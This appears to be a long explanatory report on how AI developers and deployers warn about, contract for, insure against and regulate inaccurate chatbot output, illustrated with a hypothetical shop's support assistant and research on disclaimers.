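| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | Output "may not always be accurate" | Check it before using or sharing it, and don't treat it as the "sole source of truth" |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | Outputs may be materially wrong "even if they appear accurate" | Confirm anything independently before relying on it |
| Google | 30 July 2026 (US) | No warranties about "accuracy, reliability, availability" | Don't rely on the services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice |
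| Microsoft | 24 October 2025 | Copilot "can make mistakes" and is "for entertainment purposes only" | Check information before deciding or acting, and don't rely on Copilot for important advice |

ConductAtlas' *Acknowledgment of AI Output Inaccuracy Risk* (2026), a record from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that Anthropic's terms were still dated October 2025 when captured on 21 October 2026. In an undated version of its separate terms for generative AI, Google asks users to "use discretion" before relying on the content or publishing it.

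Few people could follow these instructions fully. Someone who asks Claude to summarise a 40-page contract would have to read the contract to confirm the summary, which defeats the purpose of asking. OpenAI also forbids using output about a person for decisions that could materially affect them, such as those about jobs or housing. A landlord who uses ChatGPT's comparison of two applicants to choose between them breaks this rule even if the comparison is accurate.

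Anthropic's warning is the most informative of the four. It says that a reply may look accurate because of its "level of detail or specificity", so users learn that an exact date or page number doesn't show that an answer is correct. The other three warnings say that errors happen but don't help users recognise one.

A company can also attach the same warning to different promises. The accuracy section in an undated version of OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* matches the one in its American terms. But the American terms provide the service "as is", while the European terms commit OpenAI to "reasonable skill and care" and acknowledge the legal guarantee for consumers in the European Economic Area.

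### What businesses agree to

The shop rents its model under business terms that make the shop responsible for checking the output. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation, but not that the content will be accurate.

The shop's customers don't accept OpenAI's consumer terms when they type a question into the shop's chat window, so they don't see OpenAI's warnings. They see no warning at all unless the shop writes one.

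Some business terms restrict use instead of warning about it. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit unfinished AI products to evaluation and testing, and bar customers from showing the output to third parties. Google exempts some models on its agent platform and can permit other uses in writing. Without an exemption or written permission, the shop would break these terms if it used a preview product to answer even one customer. Such a restriction is much clearer than advice to be careful, because both sides can tell whether the shop has followed it.

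Employers can also adapt the warning their staff see. Microsoft (2025) told administrators in October 2025 that organisations would be able to bold the disclaimer in Copilot Chat and link it to their own AI policy. Bold type makes the disclaimer easier to notice, but the link is more useful because the policy can list the tasks that need a second check.

### "For entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft described its chatbot as "for entertainment purposes" before it adopted the Copilot name. Its *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, written while the Bing chatbot still had a waiting list, used that phrase and told users not to use the service for advice of any kind. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* traces the wording to 2023.

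A later version in Microsoft's archive kept the phrase and extended it beyond the search chatbot to people who paid for Copilot Pro. That version covered Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com, which few people use for entertainment.

Microsoft then rewrote the terms, effective 24 October 2025, to make them "clearer and simpler". The new version added "only" to the phrase "for entertainment purposes". It also relaxed the warning against relying on Copilot for any advice, which now covers just "important" advice. It also added sections on shopping through Copilot and on tasks that Copilot carries out for the user, who is "solely responsible" for the results. These terms do not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version in Microsoft's office software, unless a particular app states that they do.

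The line attracted little attention until April 2026, when people began sharing it on social media. Some compared it to the small print used by psychics and ghost hunters, ITPro reported. Others took it as a sign that Microsoft had no confidence in its product, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. Microsoft was already facing complaints about how heavily it had built Copilot into Windows.

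A Microsoft spokesperson told PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's time as a search companion in Bing, that it was "no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today", and that the company would change it in the next update. The phrase does date from that period, but the spokesperson left out that Microsoft had revised the whole document six months earlier, and had kept the phrase and made it stronger.

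The reply also shows that a warning can be false. Nothing could disprove "replies may contain mistakes", but "for entertainment purposes only" describes what a product is for, and Microsoft accepted that the description no longer fitted. The terms themselves contradicted it by advising users to check information "before you make decisions or act", since a user who follows that advice is using Copilot to make decisions.

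It is unclear whether Microsoft has since changed the line. Its archive of Copilot terms ends with the October 2025 text. The archive may include the version in force, or a newer version may have replaced that text. Microsoft updated its general agreement for consumer services on 30 September 2026. Its summary of the changes mentions a new name for the Copilot section and a clearer list of the versions covered, but not the entertainment line.

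The consumer version of Copilot may not last much longer. In *מיקרוסופט מרימה ידיים* ("Microsoft gives up"), published on the Israeli news site ynet in September, קאהאן (2026) reported that Microsoft was merging the consumer and business versions into a single product for business customers. A disclaimer written for a personal companion would make even less sense in a business product.

### Knowing and checking

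Companies often defend general warnings by saying that people already know AI makes mistakes. According to PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know 'information generated with AI should not be*, Google told the court in the Munich case about its AI Overviews that most users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly, and that they can check the linked sources. The court did not accept this defence.

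Most users may well know that AI can make mistakes, but very few open the links that would help them check its answers. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

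These figures are observational, and the searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. For example, someone looking up a film's release date has little reason to open a source. Still, if people are no more likely to click when a summary is wrong, about 99 in 100 wrong summaries are never checked against the sources they cite.

### Experiments with warnings

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a standing disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 participants logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered each question alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with uncertain words highlighted, and others without an explicit answer, so they had to work out the answer from the reasoning.

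These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice but generally did not improve *appropriate reliance*, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. People who become more suspicious of everything also reject answers that would have helped them. In some conditions, participants were more confident after making the wrong choice.

Suppose 2,600 of the shop's 100,000 monthly replies are wrong, and a disclaimer persuades one customer in ten to disregard whatever the assistant writes. The disclaimer would keep 260 customers from relying on a wrong reply, but 9,740 others would disregard a correct one.

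An earlier experiment was more favourable to general warnings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues asked 419 people to judge the truthfulness of genuine answers and of answers containing minor or major hallucinations. People who had seen a warning were better at detecting the hallucinations, and they did not become significantly more doubtful of the genuine answers. The effect is probably smaller in a shop's chat window, because the participants' whole task was to judge truthfulness, while a customer may be trying to return a pair of headphones.

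Wording that varies with the answer has done better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

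*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the model's normal explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

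*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the shop's situation. People researched and compared products using either an ordinary search engine or one based on a language model. Those with the language model finished faster and were about as accurate when its information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, participants who saw coloured highlighting where the model's confidence was lower spotted wrong information much more often and made better decisions than those who saw no highlighting.

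Bo and colleagues also used highlighting, with much less success. One likely reason is that a shopper can look up a highlighted measurement, while highlighted words in a logical argument give the reader nothing to look up. That suggests a flag works best when it points to a fact the user can check quickly.

Sources can help too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people who used a model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources made them rely less on wrong ones. People trying to answer a question correctly have more reason to look at sources than people searching at home, which may explain the contrast with Pew's 1%.

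All these participants knew they were in a study, and most saw a warning for less than an hour. A customer may see the same line under a chat box hundreds of times. If people gradually stop noticing it, as seems likely, short experiments will overstate a permanent warning's effect.

### Medical disclaimers that disappeared

Models used to add some specific warnings themselves. An answer about a rash, for example, would often include a reminder that the chatbot was not a doctor. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions) and searched the output for disclaimers.

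| Task | Earliest models tested | Models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 26.3% of answers had a disclaimer (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

To count as a disclaimer, the output had to acknowledge that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor was not enough, so some of the answers counted as having no disclaimer may still have told people to see a doctor.

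The remaining disclaimers did not match the level of danger. Models were more likely to include one when the question was about mental health than when it was about an emergency, a drug interaction or a laboratory result. Models that interpreted the images more accurately also tended to give fewer disclaimers. A patient who gets a rare wrong answer from a good model has even less reason to doubt it, although a developer could argue that better models need fewer warnings.

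The study counted disclaimers but did not measure their effects, so it does not show that their disappearance harmed anyone. Disclaimers that appeared in a quarter of answers, regardless of risk, may not have protected many people. But when the reply has no caveat, the only warning left is the line under the chat box, which is the same for a question about a recipe and a question about chest pain.

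### Is a general warning enough?

The best argument for a general warning is that nobody knows in advance which replies are wrong. If the deployer could identify the errors, it would correct them. It can honestly tell customers only that any reply might be wrong, and marking some replies as doubtful would suggest that the rest are safe. A general warning is also true from launch and stays true after the developer replaces the model.

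Critics respond that a disclaimer attached to every reply cannot help users tell a good reply from a bad one. It also leaves out how often replies are wrong, so users cannot judge whether checking is worth the trouble.

Suppose checking a return deadline takes two minutes, which a customer values at 50 cents, and a wrong deadline would cost $15. With an error rate of 2.6%, the expected loss from not checking is 2.6% × $15, or 39 cents, so a sensible customer would ignore the warning. If a wrong deadline would cost $200, the expected loss is $5.20, and the same customer should check. People who ignore "check important info" may therefore be choosing reasonably, but they have to choose without knowing the error rate.

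The claim that errors are unpredictable is only half right. The shop can't identify every wrong reply, but it can find groups of replies with very different error rates. The automated grader described earlier would sort a month's replies into two such groups:

| Replies | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 2,080 | 42% |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 520 | 0.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,600 | 2.6% |

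For the customer with $15 at stake, the expected loss is now about $6.20 on a flagged reply and 8 cents on any other, so it makes sense to check only flagged replies. Customers would spend about 77 minutes for each error they found if they checked all 100,000 replies, but less than five minutes if they checked only the flagged ones.

Many confidence scores are less accurate than this grader, and a poor score would flag so many correct replies that customers would not take the warnings seriously. But the shop can also give specific warnings without judging individual replies. In the earlier example, 1% of replies to routine questions were wrong, compared with 11% of replies about faulty goods. An ordinary audit can detect a difference that large.

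The worry about unflagged replies is serious. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Similarly, the shop's 520 unflagged wrong replies might mislead more customers than they would if no replies were flagged. The shop should therefore keep a general line under the chat box alongside the specific warnings.

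A specific warning describes the kind of error and how common it is, appears next to the relevant reply, and gives the customer a quick way to check. For a question about a broken kettle, the shop could write: "About one in nine of our assistant's answers about faulty goods was wrong in October. Before you post the kettle, check the deadline on your order page." The warning has to link to the customer's own order, because a general returns page would leave the customer to work out which rule applies, and the assistant may have got that wrong.

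A general disclaimer can also include an error rate. "In October, about 1 in 40 replies was wrong" takes up no more room than "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The deployer would have to continue measuring the rate to keep the disclaimer up.

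## What can a contract guarantee, and who pays when it fails?

Publishing an error rate can create a legal obligation. Suppose independent merchants also sell through the shop's site, and together pay the shop $20,000 a month to have the assistant answer their customers' questions. If the shop tells them that about 1 reply in 40 was wrong in October, and they sign up partly for that reason, the figure may become a term of the contract.

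### When a number becomes a warranty

A *warranty* is a contractual promise about a product's quality. For goods, most US states follow Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law. Under New York's typical version, in the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, a seller's statement of fact about the goods, such as "at most 2% of replies contain a false statement", can create an *express warranty* if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". Under a later paragraph, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*, the seller doesn't have to use the word "guarantee" or intend to give one, but mere opinion or praise, such as "Our assistant gives excellent answers", creates no warranty.

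A sales demonstration could also create a warranty. If a sample forms part of the bargain, the seller warrants that the whole product will match it, so a shop that demonstrates its assistant on twenty hand-picked questions may be promising, without realising it, that the assistant will answer other questions just as well.

The law also adds *implied warranties*, which apply without being stated. Goods from a regular dealer must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement, the goods must be fit for that purpose too. Neither warranty specifies an acceptable error rate. A merchant who complained that 3% of replies were wrong would have to show that this made the assistant unfit for customer support, and the industry has no accepted standard for comparison.

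Between businesses, a seller can usually remove the implied warranties by selling the product "as is", but express warranties are harder to remove. The official commentary on the code, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, calls a standard-form disclaimer "repugnant" to terms that the parties negotiated. But many written contracts include a clause stating that they contain the whole agreement, which can prevent a buyer from relying on a figure that a salesperson mentioned earlier. The merchants should therefore ask for the 2% to be written into the contract.

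Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers goods, and a model that runs on someone else's computers looks more like a service. US courts have disagreed about how far Article 2 applies to software. A written promise about accuracy binds the seller under ordinary contract law whether or not Article 2 applies, but its implied warranties may not apply.

Consumers have more protection. In the US, a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product can't disclaim the implied warranties under the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, according to Lumen Learning's business law textbook. The Act covers physical products, so it could apply to a toy with a chatbot inside but not to a chatbot subscription. Some states also restrict "as is" sales to consumers.

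The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers subscriptions. A digital service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the company's advertising into account, and the terms of use cannot remove this right. The company can fall below the standard only if it tells the consumer about the specific shortcoming and the consumer separately agrees to it. A general warning in the terms that output may be inaccurate is unlikely to be enough. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality and as described, and services to be performed with reasonable care and skill. A business can't exclude these rights either. Even between businesses, UK law requires many exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable.

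These consumer rules matter more to someone who pays for ChatGPT than to the shop's customers, who buy headphones and get the assistant with them.

### What developers promise about their service

If the shop promises the merchants a 2% error rate, it will probably bear the cost of failure alone, because the developer has made no matching promise to the shop. Developers do offer *service-level agreements*, contract terms that set a measured level of service and a remedy when the provider misses it. But these agreements cover whether the model answers and how fast.

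Microsoft (2025) sets such terms for the models it rents out through Azure, its cloud service. Google Cloud sets its terms in the *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026. OpenAI lists the terms for its faster, more expensive service in *Fast mode for API Customers*.

| Provider | Uptime | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
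| Microsoft | 99.9% | Target speed in 99% of minutes, on reserved capacity | Nothing |
| Google Cloud | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | Target speed in 99% of five-minute intervals, for three Gemini 2.5 models on reserved capacity | Nothing |
| OpenAI | 99.9% | Target speed 99% of the time, for GPT-5.6 and older models | Nothing |

Even the promise about speed leaves out the newest models. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $80 per million output tokens (pieces of words) but sets no speed for it.

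Microsoft's agreement uses the phrase "error rate" to mean the share of requests that return an error code. If the model told all 100,000 customers that they had three days to return their goods instead of 30, Microsoft's error rate would be zero. Google counts a period as downtime only if more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row, so a service that failed on 4% of requests all month would have no recorded downtime. Google also excludes requests that use its search engine to ground answers in web pages, a feature that customers may well buy to improve accuracy.

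The remedies are small too. The consultancy Redress Compliance calculates that Microsoft owes nothing for the first 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. After that, the customer gets a credit, never cash, worth 10% of the month's bill for the service, or 25% once downtime exceeds 7 hours and 12 minutes. If the shop's monthly bill is $3,000, a three-hour outage on its busiest day would earn it a $300 credit. Google's credits can reach 50% of the bill, but the customer has to ask within 30 days and supply logs, and has no other remedy for a missed target. Redress Compliance considers technical support's response time for moderately serious incidents more important than the 99.9% uptime target, because slow answers from a running service do more harm than outages.

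A customer may also struggle to prove a breach. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer complained that neither the model's responses nor the usage dashboard showed whether OpenAI was meeting its speed target. An employee replied that the contract determines whether a customer has a speed guarantee at all. Buyers will find accuracy much harder to check than speed, which a clock can measure.

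### A precedent from spam filters

Microsoft does promise accuracy for one kind of prediction. Its email filter has to decide which messages are spam, and an appendix to the same agreement sets credits for blocking legitimate business mail:

| Legitimate messages wrongly blocked | Credit |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 250,000 | 25% |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| More than 1 in 100 | 100% |

The rate is a share of all the email the filter processes. If a company receives 100,000 emails a month, a single blocked message earns it a 25% credit.

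Microsoft can offer such a strict figure partly because it excludes many messages. It doesn't count those that go to the junk folder, personal or bulk messages, or messages mostly in languages other than English. Customers have to find and report each mistake, and Microsoft then estimates the rate. They also have to accept that the classification "is subjective". The appendix shows that a company can make a financial commitment to the accuracy of a statistical system. A similar commitment for a text assistant would need a random audit, because customers wouldn't report most of its errors.

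### Why copyright is easier to promise against

The same companies have accepted a different risk from their models' output. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an *indemnity*, a promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output and to cover the cost. Each indemnity has conditions. Microsoft's, for example, covers only customers who used the filters built into the product.

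Developers have good reasons to treat copyright claims differently from wrong answers. A copyright indemnity costs nothing until somebody sues, whereas the shop's assistant gives about 2,600 wrong replies every month. A court or a settlement decides whether the developer has to pay for a copyright claim, but nobody has that role when the assistant gives a wrong return deadline. The developer also chose the training data and runs the filters that stop a model from copying it, while a wrong deadline may come from the shop's own outdated help page.

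The customer also can't easily manage the copyright risk. The reinsurer Munich Re points out in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a user cannot check whether an image resembles one of the protected works in the training data. The legal questions are also similar for every customer, so a developer already defending its training methods in court can reuse many of the same arguments. But one bad ruling could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Developers seem to prefer this rare but large risk to one that would cost them money every day.

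### An accuracy service level for the shop

The shop could nevertheless give the merchants a promise about accuracy that both sides can check. The main terms might be these:

| Term | What the contract provides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | At most 2% of replies contain a false statement about price, delivery or returns, judged by the policy in force at the time | "Accurate" on its own would invite an argument over every reply |
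| Sample | Each month, the checker draws 400 replies at random from the complete log | The shop can't choose easy replies or take more care over those in the sample |
| Checker | An outside firm that both sides appoint and pay equally; two people read each reply, and a third settles disagreements | The shop gains from a low count and the merchants from a high one |
| Exclusions | Deliberate attempts to trick the assistant, and errors in a merchant's own product details | The shop can't prevent these |
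| Handovers | The assistant passes at most 15% of questions to staff | Otherwise the shop could meet its target by answering only easy questions |
| Remedy | The merchants get back 25% of the month's fee, or $5,000, if 13 or more of the 400 replies fail | The merchants don't have to prove a loss |

It may seem odd to pay only at 13 errors, or 3.25% of the sample, when the promise is 2%. But if the true rate is exactly 2%, the average sample contains eight errors, and 41% of samples contain nine or more. Paying at nine would penalise the shop for bad luck in about five months of every year. The following figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors in a random sample:

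| True error rate | Chance of 13 or more errors in 400 | Average monthly cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.8% | $42 |
| 2% | 6% | $309 |
| 3% | 42% | $2,120 |
| 4% | 81% | $4,060 |

If the shop's error rate is right at the limit it promised, it wrongly pays a credit about 6% of the time. If the rate is double that limit, the audit catches it about 80% of the time. At a 3% error rate, merchants get worse service than they paid for but receive a credit in less than half of all months.

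Small monthly risks add up over a year. A shop with a true error rate of 2% has a 53% chance of paying at least one undeserved credit in a year, compared with about 10% for a shop at 1.5%. The shop should therefore promise a rate somewhat above what it expects to achieve. The merchants could also ask for the right to leave after three credits in a year. A shop with a true rate of 2% would reach three credits in only about 3% of years, but a shop at 4% would almost certainly reach them.

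Pooling the sample over three months would be fairer to both sides. Suppose the shop owed a credit when it found 33 or more errors in 1,200 replies. If the true error rate were 2%, the shop would pay wrongly less than 5% of the time. If it were 4%, the audit would trigger the credit about 99% of the time. However, the merchants would wait longer for their money, and they might get no credit for a very bad month if the other two were good.

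If reviewers wrongly fault one correct reply in 200, the chance of an undeserved credit rises from 6% to 20% when the true error rate is 2%. Careful checking can reduce such mistakes, but two people spending five minutes each on 400 replies need about 67 hours a month in total, a considerable cost for a contract worth $20,000.

The exclusions need the most attention in negotiation. If the shop got questions about faulty goods excluded as "complex enquiries", its measured error rate in the earlier example would fall from 2% to 1% without any improvement in the assistant.

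A credit also goes to the merchants, not to the customer who missed a deadline. The shop could meet its 2% target every month and still owe that customer a refund, so it needs a separate promise to honour what the assistant tells people.

### Paying only for results

A vendor can instead tie its whole price to results. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, introduced a price of $0.99 per resolved conversation in 2023, and its competitor Zendesk announced a similar scheme in 2024. If the agent fails and a person has to take over, the customer pays the vendor nothing for that conversation.

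Charging only for resolved conversations protects buyers from an assistant that is obviously useless, but it is a poor guarantee of accuracy. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who believes a false return deadline will do one or the other, so the wrong answer counts as a resolution. At $0.99 per resolution, 500 such conversations a month would earn the vendor $495. A vendor paid this way also has less reason to make it easy for customers to reach a person.

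Performance guarantees for support agents can have the same weakness. Intercom has offered dissatisfied new customers their money back, up to $1 million, but a business that hasn't audited its agent's replies may be satisfied with an agent that is often wrong. The shop could improve on such a contract by refusing to pay for conversations in which the customer returns with the same problem within 30 days, and by reducing the bill when the monthly audit finds false answers in "resolved" conversations.

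### Insurance against a missed target

Vendors can insure the risk of a guarantee. Munich Re has sold this insurance since 2018, when it covered a fraud-detection model, and now calls it aiSure. A vendor promises its customer a level of performance, and Munich Re compensates the customer if the model falls short, without anyone having to prove that the vendor was legally at fault. Munich Re offers separate versions for companies that use AI in their own operations and for those that fear lawsuits over discrimination.

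With this insurance, a vendor can "guarantee" perfection. In one of Munich Re's examples, a vendor promises that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and the insurer pays for any the model misses. Like the shop's promise to honour a wrong deadline, this guarantee is honest if the customer understands that it covers only the cost of errors.

In March 2026, The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reported that Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, had joined Munich Re to offer up to €15 million of cover that pays when an AI system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. Dennis Bertram, who runs AI underwriting at Mosaic, gave as examples valuing properties within 10% of the sale price, detecting 95% of manufacturing defects and detecting 98% of fraudulent transactions. According to Reinsurance News, the policy covers hallucinations, and insurers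 can settle claims quickly because settlement is based on measured performance.

In all three of Bertram's examples, a later outcome shows how accurate the output was. A house eventually sells, for instance, and its price can be compared with the valuation. Most replies to a customer have no such outcome. Insurers also need historical data before they will cover a target. If an insurer knew that the shop's true error rate was 2%, the $5,000 credit in the contract above would cost it an average of $309 a month. If the rate was equally likely to be 2% or 4%, the average would be about $2,185. By reducing that uncertainty, the shop's monthly audit could lower its premium as well as support its promise to the merchants.

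Armilla, a start-up that sells cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, uses a different trigger. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reposted by Armilla, describes policies that pay legal fees and damages when someone sues over an AI tool that has performed worse than initially expected. A single mistake isn't enough, but a fall from 95% correct answers to 85% could be. The shop's assistant could give 2,000 wrong replies every month without triggering the policy, as long as it had been equally inaccurate when Armilla assessed it. GARP, an association of risk managers, describes a second Armilla product, a reinsurer-backed performance guarantee that AI vendors can give their customers.

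The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with testing. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. It certifies AI agents against its own standard so that insurers can judge the risk. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for customer support, announced the first policy based on the certificate. The policy covers, among other things, cases where an agent gives a customer incorrect information, but ElevenLabs didn't disclose what triggers payment or how much it pays.

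ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, or about 417 per category. Even if an agent passed every test in a category, its failure rate on tests of that kind could be as high as 0.7%, by the rule of three. The tests are designed to make agents fail, so the results don't measure the error rate on ordinary calls. The certificate may well help an insurer set a price, but a deployer shouldn't present it to customers as proof of accuracy.

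It is hard to judge how readily any of these policies pay. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this type of cover already has a claims history, but didn't describe any of the claims. A buyer should therefore look closely at who measures performance and against what baseline.

### What ordinary policies now leave out

Some insurers have started to sell AI cover, while others have been excluding AI from their existing policies. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI and so might have covered the losses it caused, which is known as "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to how insurers once covered hacking by accident, then excluded it and sold separate cyber policies. According to Lyons, the main concern is that AI can repeat one error thousands of times, and insurers have little history of losses from which to set a price. The shop's outdated help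 page, described earlier, is a small example of a repeated error.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI. The other two are narrower; the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), for example, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. All three define generative AI broadly, as any system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses" (quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

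By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The evidence doesn't establish the title's claim about thousands of policies. That claim appears to rest on a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in force in 49 states, but the records come from filings with state regulators, which allow an insurer to use an exclusion and don't show how many policies contain it. An executive who helped write the standard exclusions said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A lawyer interviewed for the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge more for AI risks instead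 of excluding them.

The standard exclusions would make little difference for most of the shop's errors, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss from a wrong refund date. They would matter if the assistant told someone that a damaged kettle was safe to use and the kettle caused a fire. For financial losses, the shop would claim on its professional liability (errors and omissions) policy. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. It applies to any content or communication that a business creates or sends using AI, which includes everything the assistant does. Other professional policies still cover AI but cap the amount. A broker told the Financial Times that a $5 million policy might pay only $25,000 for AI-related losses.

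Insurers don't yet have much evidence that businesses like the shop cause large losses. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) covers a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, and companies that merely use AI barely appear in the study's data. That may mean the risk is small, or that customers with a $15 loss don't sue. The shop should read its insurance policies before it promises the merchants anything, since it may have to pay claims itself.

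### Promising a process

A deployer that can't afford to guarantee results can promise to follow a procedure. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. It lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, as Sunil (2026) notes in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

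| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Nolla can keep this promise no matter how often its AI is wrong, and anyone with access to the records can check whether it did. One unapproved prescription among the first 100 patients would break it. Checking it requires no statistics, which is a great advantage over the 2% promise.

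The promise gives patients less assurance about results. If physicians approved all of the first 100 patients' prescriptions without a change, the share that a physician would reject could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients, the limit would be 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians notice every problem, but people who approve a long run of good decisions may start to pay less attention.

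State officials can allow such experiments because the Utah Office of AI Policy may adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An earlier pilot lets the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, its AI could not act alone until physicians had reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that they check about 10% at random. If one renewal in 100 were wrong, the sample would pick up only about one of the ten wrong renewals in every 1,000 that the AI issued.

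That loosening has drawn criticism. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state in April 2026 to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under such designs. Supporters can reply that continuous review would remove most of the savings, and that a well-run sample can reveal a common problem. Finding the problem that way protects future patients but does little for someone who has already taken the wrong medicine.

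The wording of a process promise has to change with the process. Nolla can tell its 50th patient that a doctor will approve the prescription first. The 300th can expect only a later review, and the 600th may get no review. "Supervised by physicians" would arguably be true for all three, but the 600th patient would probably take it to mean that a doctor had seen the prescription. Likewise, if the shop's staff approve every refund in the assistant's first month and only one in ten after that, the shop has to remove "checked by our team" from the chat window on the day the full checks end.

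## When does an accuracy claim break consumer protection law?

If the shop leaves "checked by our team" in the chat window after it stops doing full checks, a regulator can act even if no customer has a contract that covers the assistant. Consumer protection law applies to advertising and chat windows as well as contracts, and the regulator usually doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money.

### Deception and evidence

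In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, set out its test for deception in 1983. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) lists the test's three parts: a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, those consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the point must be *material*, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. A claim that meets this test is deceptive regardless of the company's motives.

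A correct number can still be deceptive under this test. Suppose the shop advertises its assistant as "98% accurate" because 98% of the assistant's claims are true, but merchants reasonably think the figure means that 98% of its replies are free of false claims. In fact, a fifth of the replies contain a false claim. The advertisement is deceptive if the difference would affect the merchants' decision to pay $20,000 a month.

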